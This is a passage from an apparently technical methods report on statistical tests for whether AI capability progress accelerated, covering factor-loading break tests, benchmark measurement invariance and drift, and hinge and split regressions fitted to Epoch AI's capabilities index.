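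Koo and colleagues address this with two further tests, which the analyst runs after choosing a break date or estimating it with another method. They extract the factors separately from the periods before and after the date, and scale them to a variance of one in each period. They then use the loadings from the two periods to obtain Z and W in the earlier decomposition, Λ₂ = Λ₁Z + W.

The Z-test tests the null hypothesis that the covariance matrix of the factors is the same in both periods. With one factor, this means Z² = 1. The W-test tests the null hypothesis that W is zero, meaning the new loadings are only a rescaling or mixing of the old ones. Both statistics have standard chi-squared distributions in large samples, and Koo and colleagues report that the tests perform reasonably well in smaller ones.

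For example, suppose three series have loadings of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, and the factor's standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6. If we scale the factor to a variance of one in both periods, the estimated loadings in the second period are 0.6, 0.48 and 0.3. A conventional test would indicate a break in all three loadings. The decomposition gives Z = 0.6 and W = 0, so only the Z-test should reject. The factor variance has fallen by 1 − 0.6² = 64%.

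If both tests reject, the loadings may have changed alone, as when benchmark B's loading doubled in the earlier example, or together with the factor variance. Checking whether the factor has started to rise faster requires a separate test on the factor's path, because the Z-test does not measure this.

The table compares the tests. The detection rates in its second and third rows come from Chen and colleagues' simulation with 100 series, 100 dates and two true factors.

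| Test | Question | Main weakness | Simulation results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breitung and Eickmeier, one series | Did this series' loadings change? | Can miss a large common break if the analyst extracts extra factors | 5.1% false alarms with persistent errors |
| Breitung and Eickmeier, joint | Did any loadings change? | Needs independent idiosyncratic components | Detects 100% of breaks with two factors, 22% with three |
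| Chen and colleagues | Did the relationship among the estimated factors change? | Needs the extra factor that the break creates | Detects 5.6% of breaks with two factors, 97% with three |
| Han and Inoue | Did the estimated factors' variances or covariances change? | Cannot separate loadings from factor variance | Less power than Chen and colleagues' test in small samples, similar power in large ones |
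| Koo and colleagues, Z-test | Did the factors' covariance matrix change at this date? | Counts proportional loading changes as factor changes | Reasonable performance reported |
| Koo and colleagues, W-test | Did the pattern of loadings change at this date? | Misses proportional loading changes | Reasonable performance reported |

### What the tests found in economic data

Breitung and Eickmeier found a loading break in January 1984 in 55% of 132 US series when they used nine factors, and in 48% when they used six. They found breaks for inventories, consumer prices, the central bank's interest rate and the production of durable consumer goods, but not for non-durable consumer goods or total consumption. They conclude that the Great Moderation had several causes, including changes in monetary policy, inventory management and financial integration.

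The joint test also rejected stability at almost every other date tried, so its significant result for January 1984 is weak evidence that the break happened in that month. The fit of the model is more informative, because a break in January 1984 made the data more probable than a break at any other date tried.

Chen and colleagues found an earlier date in 109 quarterly US series from 1959 to 2006. Different information criteria suggested between two and six factors, so they ran the test with each number. The test rejected stability only with five and six factors, and the largest statistics were around 1979 and 1980. Chen and colleagues suggest the second oil crisis and its effect on monetary policy as a possible explanation. The two studies use different data and methods, and together they support a change in the loadings around that time more strongly than they support any exact date.

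In their tests, Koo and colleagues found both a change in the factor variance and breaks in the loadings around the Great Moderation, and again around the Great Recession, which accompanied the 2008 financial crisis.

The choice of correction for persistent errors can change the results a lot in real data. In Breitung and Eickmeier's euro-area data, their preferred test found a loading break at the Maastricht treaty of 1992 in 18% of the series, while adjusting only the standard errors gave 63%. For the creation of the European Central Bank in 1999, the shares were 40% and 60%. The lower figures are more believable because the adjusted standard errors gave too many false alarms in the simulations.

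### Conditions for using the critical values

The standard critical values are derived by letting both the number of series N and the number of dates T grow without limit. The test statistics follow their theoretical distributions when T is large, and the estimated factors are precise enough to be treated as known when N is large.

The tests also need many series (N) relative to the number of dates (T). Breitung and Eickmeier, Chen and colleagues, and Han and Inoue all require √T/N to approach zero. A longer sample lets a test detect smaller changes, so errors in the factor estimates that were harmless in a shorter sample can start to matter, and only more series can reduce them. Han and Inoue's test may need the stricter condition that T^(2/3)/N approaches zero, depending on how the analyst allows for persistence.

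There is no cut-off for √T/N in a particular table, but the ratio allows a rough comparison. It is 0.17 for Breitung and Eickmeier's US data, which cover 528 months and 132 series. If each AI model counts as one date, it is 0.45 for Krakauer's 39 models and 14 benchmarks, even before allowing for missing scores, and 0.82 for Zhu's 96 complete rows and 12 benchmarks. The critical values are therefore probably less accurate for AI data.

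The tests also assume stationary factors, whose averages and variances stay the same over time. A trend violates this assumption even without a break. Suppose the estimated factor rises steadily from −5 to 5 while all the loadings stay constant. Its average square is 14.6 over the first quarter of the period and 6.25 over the rest. Han and Inoue's test compares these averages, so it could falsely indicate a break in the loadings.

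Finally, there must be enough observations on both sides of the candidate date. Breitung and Eickmeier note that their test has little power near the start and end of the sample. In a series of 13 frontier models, excluding candidate dates in the first and last 15% of the sample would still allow a date with only two models on one side, far too few to estimate a new set of loadings.

For short samples, Boldea and Hall recommend a bootstrap, which uses simulated data to find the critical value. For a test based on a regression, such as the second stage of Chen and colleagues' procedure, the analyst does the following:

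1. Fit the regression without a break, and keep the fitted values and residuals.
2. Multiply each residual by +1 or −1 at random, and add the results to the fitted values to get an artificial series without a break.
3. Search this series for a break in the same way as the real one, and record the largest statistic.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 400 to 1,000 times, and use the 95th percentile of the recorded statistics as the 5% critical value.

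In the simulations that Boldea and Hall cite, this works better than the standard tables. It also remains valid if the variance of the data changes over time, as it did in the Great Moderation. But it assumes that the regression errors cannot be predicted from the past, and it takes the estimated factors as given. With a dozen benchmarks, the critical value would leave out the error in the estimated factors, which is one of the largest sources of uncertainty.

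## Checking that benchmarks still measure the same ability

The econometric tests need benchmarks with informative scores from both before and after a possible break. Few benchmarks have such scores in a table as sparse as the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

Release date is also a poor way to divide AI models, because non-reasoning models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash came out after the reasoning model o1. A test that splits the table at o1's release would put both kinds in the later group, making any change in the loadings due to reasoning training harder to detect.

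Psychologists often work with this kind of data, comparing groups of people who have no natural order and took partly different tests. They check for measurement invariance, which means that the tests have the same loadings and intercepts in both groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) cites a more general definition from Meredith (1993), that the distribution of scores among test-takers of equal ability does not depend on the group. For AI, this means a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model of equal capability should have the same expected score on every benchmark.

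### Three levels of invariance

The analyst tests for invariance in three steps, each stricter than the last:

1. **The same factor pattern.** The same benchmarks load on the same factors in both groups. This fails if, for example, reasoning models need a separate mathematics factor and other models do not.
2. **Equal loadings.** One extra unit of capability has the same effect on a benchmark in both groups.
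3. **Equal intercepts.** Models of equal capability get the same expected score. In the ECI's logistic model, equal loadings and intercepts mean that each benchmark has one slope and one difficulty for everyone.

The invariance needed to support a claim about acceleration depends on how the analyst measures the pace of progress. If they fit separate trends to non-reasoning and reasoning models, equal loadings are enough to compare the two slopes. If they use a single frontier series that runs from non-reasoning to reasoning models, they also need equal intercepts. Suppose capability rises by 0.5 units a year throughout, but the benchmarks overstate every reasoning model's capability by 0.3 units. Measured capability then rises by 1.3 units between the last non-reasoning record and a reasoning record two years later. That is 0.65 units a year, so progress seems to have become 30% faster.

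### The Flynn effect as a precedent

Average IQ scores rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect. It was unclear whether general ability had gone up or people had become better at particular kinds of test. The same question now applies to AI benchmark scores.

We can test for invariance because, if it holds, a rise in the common factor should raise each subtest score in proportion to its loading. Suppose three subtests have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. If the factor rises by 0.5, they should gain 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. If they instead gain 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, the factor would have to rise by about 0.13 to explain the first gain, 0.5 to explain the second and 1.5 to explain the third. No single rise fits all three, so at least some of the intercepts must have changed.

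In *Are Intelligence Tests Measurement Invariant over Time?*, Wicherts and colleagues (2004) applied this test to five published comparisons of an older and a newer cohort. Three comparisons came from the Netherlands, one from Denmark and one from Estonia, with cohorts about ten to sixty years apart. They fitted a factor model to both cohorts at once and added the equality requirements step by step. Invariance failed in all five comparisons, mainly because the intercepts differed. They concluded that the score gains were not simply increases in the common factors the tests were meant to measure.

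The factors may also have risen, since part of a gain can come from the factor and the rest from shifts in individual subtests. An analyst who finds the same pattern in AI scores should therefore estimate how much of the acceleration remains after allowing for the benchmarks that shifted, rather than dismiss all of it.

### How a benchmark can drift

Psychologists say a test item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when it works differently for two groups of equal ability. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, stress that a difference in scores alone is not DIF, since one group may be more able. DIF between test-takers from different periods is usually called item parameter drift.

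We can treat each benchmark as an item and write its log-odds for reasoning models as

(α_b + γ_b)C_m − α_b D_b + δ_b

where α_b and D_b are the benchmark's slope and difficulty for non-reasoning models. If δ_b is 0.5 and γ_b is zero, the benchmark favours all reasoning models by the same amount on the log-odds scale, and a model that should score 50% gets 62%. If γ_b is not zero, the advantage depends on the model's capability. Saturation is not drift in this sense, because the logistic curve already allows for scores that level off near 100%.

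Changes in test conditions can cause drift even if the questions stay the same. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, model a score as true performance plus separate terms for question phrasing, sampling settings, context and random error. The first three do not average out if they differ systematically between old and new models. This is a risk for the ECI because its outside data sources often tested different models with different scaffolds (the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions). If newer models tend to get better tools, the index will include the effect of those tools in its estimates of capability.

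Scoring can drift too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studied human votes on pairs of answers from models that had not changed. For 17 of the 18 models, voters became significantly more likely to call both answers bad, and the average increase was 1.40 percentage points a month. Subtracting the monthly changes seen in pairs without the model in question reduced the average trend to 0.19 points. Including a few unchanged models in every round of testing can therefore reveal a shift in standards.

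When another AI model judges the answers, *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes regularly having the current judge rescore a fixed set of items with human labels. Since the items and labels stay the same, any lasting change in these scores must come from the judge.

A new version of a benchmark can also change its scale. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven AI systems on versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time horizon. One doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.21 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. An analyst who used the old version for older models and the new version for newer models could therefore mistake steady progress for a speed-up of about a fifth.

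The choice of scale affects such comparisons. For six systems on MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, Costa found a slope of 1.31 in raw percentages but 0.98 in log-odds. The log-odds result is consistent with equal slopes, but its interval of 0.79 to 1.16 also allows a fairly large difference.

### Training on the test task

Developers can make a benchmark easier for their models without leaking any of its questions, by training on similar questions or on the same answer format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and do not consider it cheating. It still distorts comparisons, because a model that has practised multiple-choice questions may beat an equally capable model that has not.

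Models can be compared more fairly if they all get the same practice before the test. "Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" did this by fine-tuning older and newer open models on the same task-relevant data, then comparing models with similar training compute. The newer models' lead on MMLU and the mathematics benchmark GSM8K largely disappeared after the extra training. Much of the apparent progress at a given amount of compute had therefore come from preparation for these kinds of task. Outside analysts usually can't repeat this with the leading closed models because they can't train them.

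*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used only scores to check whether developers target the benchmarks they report. Using benchmarks from 2024 or later, it estimated capabilities once from those that at least one major developer had publicly reported and once from those that none had. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about 2.6 months of progress at 0.55 units a year. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size (p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37), so this is weak evidence of targeting.

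It is even weaker evidence about acceleration, because the 0.12 units are an average over all the models. A constant advantage of 0.12 units would leave the trend unchanged. To look for drift, the analyst should check whether the advantage is larger for newer models.

### A test for reasoning and non-reasoning models

An analyst can test AI benchmarks for invariance as follows:

1. Divide the models into reasoning and non-reasoning groups according to how they work, without looking at their scores. If a model can run in both modes, treat each mode as a separate row, but remember that the two rows are not independent.
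2. Choose candidate anchors, which are benchmarks that link the two groups. Both groups need plenty of scores between about 10% and 90%, with the same prompts, tools and scoring.
3. Fit the logistic model to both groups together, with one slope and one difficulty for each anchor.
4. Free one anchor at a time by letting its slope and difficulty differ between the groups, and record how much the fit improves.
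5. If the largest improvement is significant, free that anchor permanently and repeat the fourth step with the rest.
6. Re-estimate the index without the anchors that drifted, and compare the slope ratio with the original one.

The analyst can compare the fits using twice the increase in log-likelihood from freeing an anchor. In large samples without drift, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, because freeing an anchor adds one slope and one difficulty. The 5% critical value is 5.99 for one anchor, or about 9.6 for six anchors with a Bonferroni correction. With a few dozen models, simulating the critical value is safer. To do this, the analyst generates many artificial tables from the fit without drift, leaves the same cells empty, and runs the whole search on each table.

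Epoch AI's own evaluations are natural candidates for anchors because they use consistent setups. In the 2025 data they were FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified. But three of the five test mathematics and a fourth tests programming, and developers train reasoning models heavily on problems in both fields. These four could therefore drift in the same direction.

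An example that Wallin and Huang use for another purpose shows how the search works. Five benchmarks have slopes of one. The first three have not changed, while the log-odds on the fourth and fifth have shifted by 0.6 and 0.8 in favour of the newer group. If all the scores are equally precise, each benchmark's apparent shift is its true shift minus the average shift of the other anchors.

| | True shift | All five as anchors | Fifth freed | Fourth and fifth freed |
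|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks 1 to 3 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Benchmark 4 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | freed |
| Benchmark 5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | freed | freed |
| Overstatement of the newer group's capability | | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0 |

At first, the three sound benchmarks seem to have become harder for the newer models. It is better to free only the worst benchmark at each step, because an analyst who freed every suspicious one at once might discard all five. This stepwise search also removes an error of 0.28 units, about six months of frontier progress.

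A freed benchmark can stay in the analysis. With separate parameters for each group, it can still help rank models within a group, but it no longer affects the comparison between groups. Psychologists call this partial invariance.

The search works here because most of the benchmarks have not shifted. If three of the five had shifted by 0.8, the other two would stand out, so the search would free them and settle on a capability difference 0.8 units too large. Wallin and Huang warn that a selection procedure can converge without finding invariant anchors, and that confidence intervals are usually unreliable if the analyst chooses the anchors from the same data and then treats them as known.

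### When the anchor itself drifts

The error is largest when a single drifting benchmark links the groups. If the analyst uses only the fifth benchmark as the anchor, the model assumes that its shift of 0.8 is zero and raises the newer group's estimated capability by 0.8 units instead. That is almost a year and a half of progress at 0.55 units a year. The three sound benchmarks now appear to have shifted by −0.8 and the fourth by −0.2. The predicted scores are exactly the same as before, so checking the model's fit would not reveal the error.

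A change in the anchor's slope is worse for a claim about acceleration. If the slope doubles for reasoning models and the analyst holds it constant, progress within that group will seem twice as fast as it is.

When the slopes are equal, the difference between two benchmarks' shifts is the same whichever anchor the analyst uses. In both versions of the example, the fifth benchmark has shifted by 0.2 more than the fourth. The analyst can therefore report that one benchmark has shifted relative to another, but needs outside evidence to tell which of them changed.

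*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses WinoGrande to set the zero and unit of its scale, but all 38 benchmarks link old and new models, so drift in WinoGrande alone would distort the estimates less than if it were the only link. Replacing WinoGrande with other benchmarks changed the estimated capabilities very little. This is a good check on the choice of scale but provides little evidence about drift, because every version of the fit gave each benchmark the same parameters for all models. The ECI's two anchor models don't address drift either, since they only fix the scale.

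### Evidence from AI models so far

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test invariance between generations or families of AI models in this way. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, calls the detection of DIF across model families "still nascent". *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) fits factor models to both versions of Hugging Face's leaderboard and notes that research on language models has largely ignored the assumption of equal loadings. It suggests linking the two versions through the BIG-Bench tasks they share, but leaves this to future work.

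The closest studies mostly compare versions of a benchmark, as Costa does, rather than earlier and later models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses anchor questions to look for DIF, but between language versions of the same benchmark. Krakauer does compare earlier models with reasoning models, but included too few reasoning models to show whether the factor pattern or the loadings had changed.

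Costa's power calculations give a rough idea of how much data a proper test would need. With six or seven shared systems, the comparisons could reliably detect only slope differences of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take 23 to 31 systems, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. A test between groups of models is designed differently, but it would probably also need dozens of models with scores on the same unsaturated benchmarks. Evaluators could collect these scores by rerunning older models alongside new ones under the same conditions.

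## Testing for a break in the path of the capability factor

If the benchmarks still measure the same ability, an analyst can treat the estimated capability factor as an ordinary time series and test whether its slope has changed. Most published tests use the frontier series of the ECI. They show it rising about twice as fast since some point in 2024, but their results differ on the date and on whether the trend bent or jumped.

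### A regression with a hinge

The simplest model of a change of pace consists of two straight lines that meet at the break date:

ECI_t = a + b t + c × max(0, t − τ) + e_t

Here t is the release date in years and τ (tau) is the break date. The hinge term, which contains c, is zero before the break and grows by c points a year afterwards, so the slope is b before the break and b + c after it. The slope ratio is (b + c)/b, and the null hypothesis of no break is c = 0.

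If the analyst knows τ, this is an ordinary linear regression. Otherwise, they can run the regression for every plausible date and keep the date with the smallest sum of squared residuals.

Epoch AI tested for a break in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in December 2025. The standard ECI leaves out models from before 2023, so Epoch AI relaxed its rules to admit some earlier ones, including models with only three benchmark scores. The extended data covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. Epoch AI tried 5,000 break dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.85.

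A hinge always fits at least as well as a single line, so the comparison has to penalise the extra parameters. Epoch AI used two standard criteria, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). With n observations, k parameters and a sum of squared residuals RSS, the AIC is n ln(RSS/n) + 2k. The BIC replaces 2k with k ln n. Lower values are better for both.

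| Model | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two segments | 4 (including the date) | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The AIC difference of 5.2 corresponds to an evidence ratio of e^(5.2/2), or about 13.5, in favour of the hinge. The BIC difference corresponds to a Bayes factor of 5.7. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 frontier points 2,000 times, the hinge had a lower AIC than the single line in 90% of the samples and a lower BIC in about 80%.

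The resampling shows that the result does not depend on one or two models. It doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because the samples come from data that already contain the apparent break. To estimate that rate, the analyst has to simulate data with a steady trend and count how often a similar break appears.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also fitted two segments to its frontier series, with slopes of 0.352 and 0.689 units a year (about 8.4 and 16.4 ECI points), a ratio of 1.95. The paper dates the break to April 2024 in the text but to March in a figure caption. The close agreement with the December estimate is unsurprising, since both use nearly the same data. The paper calls its detection method ad hoc, and in simulations the method often flagged accelerations that had not happened.

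METR's time horizon shows a break in the same year. Epoch AI found that its logarithm rose 40% faster from October 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites METR's own finding that the doubling time fell from seven months to four, which is a speed-up of 75%. A speed-up of 40% would only have shortened it to five months. (A later section discusses whether the two measures corroborate each other.)

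### The test statistic and the cost of the search

We can recover a conventional test statistic from the AIC values. The terms in n cancel when we subtract one AIC from the other:

48.8 − 43.6 = 17 × ln(RSS₁/RSS₂) + 2 × (2 − 4)

RSS₁ belongs to the single line and RSS₂ to the hinge. The logarithm is therefore (5.2 + 4)/17 = 0.541, and the ratio is about 1.72. The single line leaves 72% more squared error. For a given date, the hinge adds one coefficient, and the regression has 17 − 3 = 14 degrees of freedom left:

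F = (1.72 − 1) × 14/1 ≈ 10

The 5% critical value of F with 1 and 14 degrees of freedom is 4.6. If Epoch AI had picked 8 April 2024 before looking at the data, an F of 10 would have a p-value of about 0.7%.

But the date came from a search, which requires a higher critical value. Econometricians call a test based on the largest F a sup-F test (from "supremum"). Moving the hinge by a few days hardly changes the fit, so trying 5,000 dates amounts to far fewer than 5,000 separate tests. For 17 evenly spaced points with independent, normally distributed errors, the 5% critical value for a search over the middle 80% of the period is just under 9, by a standard approximation. An F of 10 then has a p-value of about 3%, so the break is still significant at the 5% level, but by a smaller margin than if the date had been fixed in advance.

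The real points are unevenly spaced, and their errors vary in size. The six models before the break account for about 80% of the sum of squared residuals. Bruce Hansen's 2017 bootstrap for a kink at an unknown point handles both problems. It works much like the bootstrap that Boldea and Hall recommend for short samples, but it takes the residuals from the hinge regression at its best date and multiplies each by a standard normal draw instead of by +1 or −1. The products alone form the artificial series. The p-value is the share of artificial series in which the same search gives a larger F than it does in the real series.

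The artificial series doesn't need a trend because both statistical models include a linear trend that would absorb it. Each residual also stays at its original date, so noisy early AI models remain noisy in the simulations.

Searching for a break date can change whether a break is statistically significant. *TasteVal* (October 2026), which compares AI systems' judgement about experiments with that of human experts, fitted separate lines before and after each model's release date, with at least three models on each side. For one measure, the performance multiplier, F peaked at 7.2 on 11 December 2025. If that date had been fixed beforehand, this would have been significant with ten or more models, since the critical value would be at most about 5.1. The bootstrap p-value was 0.12, so the researchers kept the single trend.

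The other measure in *TasteVal*, the compute multiplier, did have a clear break in December 2025. The break remained when the paper plotted this measure against the ECI instead of the date, so a faster rise in general capability would not explain it.

### Errors that carry over from one record to the next

These p-values assume the errors are independent. If capability follows a random walk with drift, one unusually large step raises every later score too. Such a series can stray from a straight line for a long time, which is easy to mistake for a change of slope.

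The 13 records by reasoning models in the September 2026 data from Epoch AI show how much the assumption matters. An ordinary regression gives a slope of 14.2 points a year with a standard error of 0.6. If we treat the same scores as a random walk, the average gain from the first record to the last is 14.9 points a year, with a standard error of about 3.5. The second standard error is probably too large, because it counts measurement error in the scores as real movement in capability.

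Pierre Perron and Tomoyoshi Yabu proposed a test in 2009 for analysts who don't know whether the errors die out or accumulate forever. For each candidate date, they estimate the share of each error that carries over to the next one. If the share is close to one, they set it to exactly one. They then subtract that share of the previous value from every observation, which leaves nearly independent errors, and test for the break in the transformed data. Finally, they average the test statistics across all the dates, giving larger ones extra weight. The critical values are nearly the same in both cases.

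The test needs a long, regular series, and 17 irregular records are too few to estimate persistence well. A rougher check is whether the conclusion holds at both extremes: frontier models scatter independently around a trend, or they follow a random walk, in which each model's deviation from the trend carries over fully to the next. In the September data, the frontier rose by 3.0 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 14.9 points a year from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The evidence for an acceleration is strong under independent scatter but only moderate under the random walk, where the gap between these rates is about 2.2 standard errors. That would be borderline even if the break date had been chosen in advance.

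### What the start date changes

Epoch AI also estimated how uncertain its results are, by resampling the models and refitting everything each time:

| Quantity | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break | 6 points a year | 11 points a year |
| Slope after the break | 13 points a year | 18 points a year |
| Slope ratio | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Break date | 17 March 2023 | 19 August 2024 |

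The data barely constrain the date of the break, and the size of the speed-up is uncertain mostly because the early pace is uncertain. Only six of the 17 records came before April 2024, and four of those came out between December 2021 and March 2022. The early slope therefore depends on how far GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored above a small cluster of older models, whose scores are very imprecise. The 90% interval for GPT-3.5, for instance, runs from 104 to 122.

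If we drop the four oldest records and refit the hinge to the other 13, the later slope barely changes, at 16.0 points a year. The best fit now leaves only GPT-4 before the break, and the break could fall anywhere between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus without changing the fit. With a break on the day Opus came out, the early slope is 1.3 points a year and the slope ratio is 12. Epoch AI notes that its conclusions don't change substantially without the older models. That is true of the acceleration itself, but the ratio of 1.85 depends on including those models.

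GPT-4 causes this difference. It scored 126, while the later line, extended back to March 2023, would predict about 112. A series that starts with GPT-4 therefore starts at a peak, and the following year looks like a standstill. Starting in late 2021 includes the steep climb to GPT-4 and gives a more reasonable early pace.

The start date can also create false records, since the first model in any table is always a record. The standard ECI data begin in 2023, so a running maximum computed from them would start with LLaMA-65B at about 110 points in February and jump by more than 16 points when GPT-4 came out 18 days later. LLaMA-65B was never at the frontier, because GPT-3.5 was already more capable a year earlier. Epoch AI avoids this by starting its non-reasoning trend with GPT-4, but that choice brings back the problem of the peak.

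### Eight curves on four metrics

The December analysis compared the hinge only with a straight line. A curve that steepens gradually would also beat a straight line, and the hinge would then mark a date on which nothing in particular happened. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves, where t is the time in years since the first observation:

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
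| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Differs between the two groups, with a possible jump |
| Piecewise linear | One line or a hinge, whichever has the lower BIC | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises |
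| Exponential | a + b e^(ct) | Rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

The study compared the curves by how well they forecast. It fitted each one to the data up to a cut-off (June 2024 for the ECI), measured its prediction errors for later models, added one more observation and repeated the process. The main measure was the typical error over the following six months. A flexible curve that only fits noise in the earlier data does badly on this test.

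The four metrics were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, a single line did clearly worse than the accelerating curves. The reasoning split did best across those three, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and a slope two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well at forecasting individual metrics, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the exact shape of the growth.

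On WeirdML V2, the single line did best. Epoch AI suggests that the acceleration doesn't show up on this benchmark because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But the data include only about one year of models from before the reasoning era, so a break could easily go unnoticed.

The three metrics that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, which lets developers train models with large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks. The ECI's slope may therefore have changed because progress sped up on the benchmarks that dominate the index, not in every kind of ability.

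### A bend in April or a jump in September

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models with data up to 1 September. The reasoning frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and the non-reasoning frontier by 6 points a year from March 2023 to February 2025. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

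In the hinge model, progress sped up in April 2024 without a jump, five months before the first reasoning models, whereas in the split model it kept its old pace until September, then jumped and continued on a steeper line. The hinge model's interval for the date of the speed-up ends on 19 August, shortly before o1-preview came out, which seems to rule out reasoning models as the cause.

It doesn't, because the interval assumes there was no jump. If we extend the reasoning line backwards, it meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024. Two connected segments can't reproduce a sudden rise in September, so the fit has to begin the steep segment earlier to reach the later scores. A jump in September would therefore produce an estimated bend some months earlier, much like the one in April.

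We can compare the split and the hinge on the published scores. The split fits two separate lines and has four coefficients if we fix its date at the arrival of reasoning models. The hinge has three coefficients and a searched date, so AIC penalises the two models equally. On the 17 records from December 2025, the hinge leaves a squared error of 138 and the split leaves 133, which is practically a tie. On the 18 overall records in the September 2026 data, which begin with GPT-4, the best hinge leaves 31 and the split leaves 19, which favours the split by about 8.5 points of AIC. The newer data thus favour a jump at the arrival of reasoning models, though analysts also chose this date after seeing the scores.

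There is evidence on the other side within the non-reasoning series. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024, only 0.3 points above GPT-4 from almost a year before. By February 2025, GPT-4.5 had reached 137.6. Non-reasoning models gained about 11 points in that year, so their average of 6 points a year hides a flat year and a fast one. If only long chains of reasoning had sped up progress, models without them should have continued at their old pace. (Some of the flat year may be an illusion, since GPT-4's interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1.)

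The label "reasoning" is also rough. Epoch AI counts every model up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. Around the same time, according to Epoch AI, developers used more reinforcement learning after the initial training and let models use more computing power to answer. Some of this could have helped non-reasoning models too. At best, a break test can date a change to within some months, so it can't separate changes that came this close together.

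Another account predicts that the fast period will end. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models METR's time horizons as a combination of a base component and a reasoning component, each following an S-curve. According to the fitted curves, the base component passed its steepest point just after o1-preview came out and the reasoning component will soon pass its own, so capabilities should level off. The paper measures how well its curves fit the data used to estimate them, which is little evidence of how well they forecast. The ECI has not levelled off so far, and it shows no sign of a second acceleration. Its reasoning frontier rose by 14.8 points a year from September 2024 to December 2025, and by 15.0 points a year from then until June 2026.

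### Checking a new model against the trend

A break test needs several models released after the suspected break. With only one new model, the analyst can instead use a prediction interval, the range where the next frontier model should fall if the trend has not changed.

Epoch AI built its interval from 500 resampled versions of the ECI. In each version, it fitted a line to the reasoning frontier and used the scatter around that line to get a t-distribution for the next score. It then averaged the 500 distributions and took the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles. The interval covers the uncertainty in the ECI scores and the usual spread of frontier models around their trend. It leaves out the standard allowance for error in each fitted line. Including that allowance would widen the part of the interval that comes from scatter by about 17% in early September 2026.

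For 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the trend gives 165.3, with an interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Epoch AI's score for Astra is 167 (or 166 in Lee's comparison of subject scores). Both scores are slightly above the trend and well inside the interval, so Astra fits the existing trend even though it set records on several benchmarks.

But the interval would miss many real changes. The trend line had reached 162.0 on 9 June, the date of the last record used in the fit. Capability would have had to rise by about 38 points a year, or 2.7 times the current pace, to reach 170.8 by 3 September. A doubling of the pace that began in June would most likely have gone unnoticed. The check becomes more sensitive when several models in a row fall on the same side of the line.

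### Problems with the series itself

All of these estimates treat the frontier series as a given set of observations, but it is the product of several choices and estimates.

A running maximum contains no observations for periods without progress. The December series has no record between March 2023 and February 2024, and six between April and November 2025. Ordinary regression gives every record the same weight, so months when records came quickly have more influence on the fit. The daily series in the April 2026 study avoid this by weighting each period by its length.

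Errors in individual scores can also have a large effect on the slopes, particularly at the ends of a short series. GPT-4 is the first of the ten non-reasoning records and came almost a year before the next. If its true score were at the bottom of its interval, the non-reasoning slope would be 8.8 points a year instead of 6.4, and the slope ratio would fall from 2.2 to 1.6. At the top of the interval, the slope would be 4.7 and the ratio 3.0. This range of ratios, which comes from uncertainty about one model, is nearly as wide as the published interval for the December ratio.

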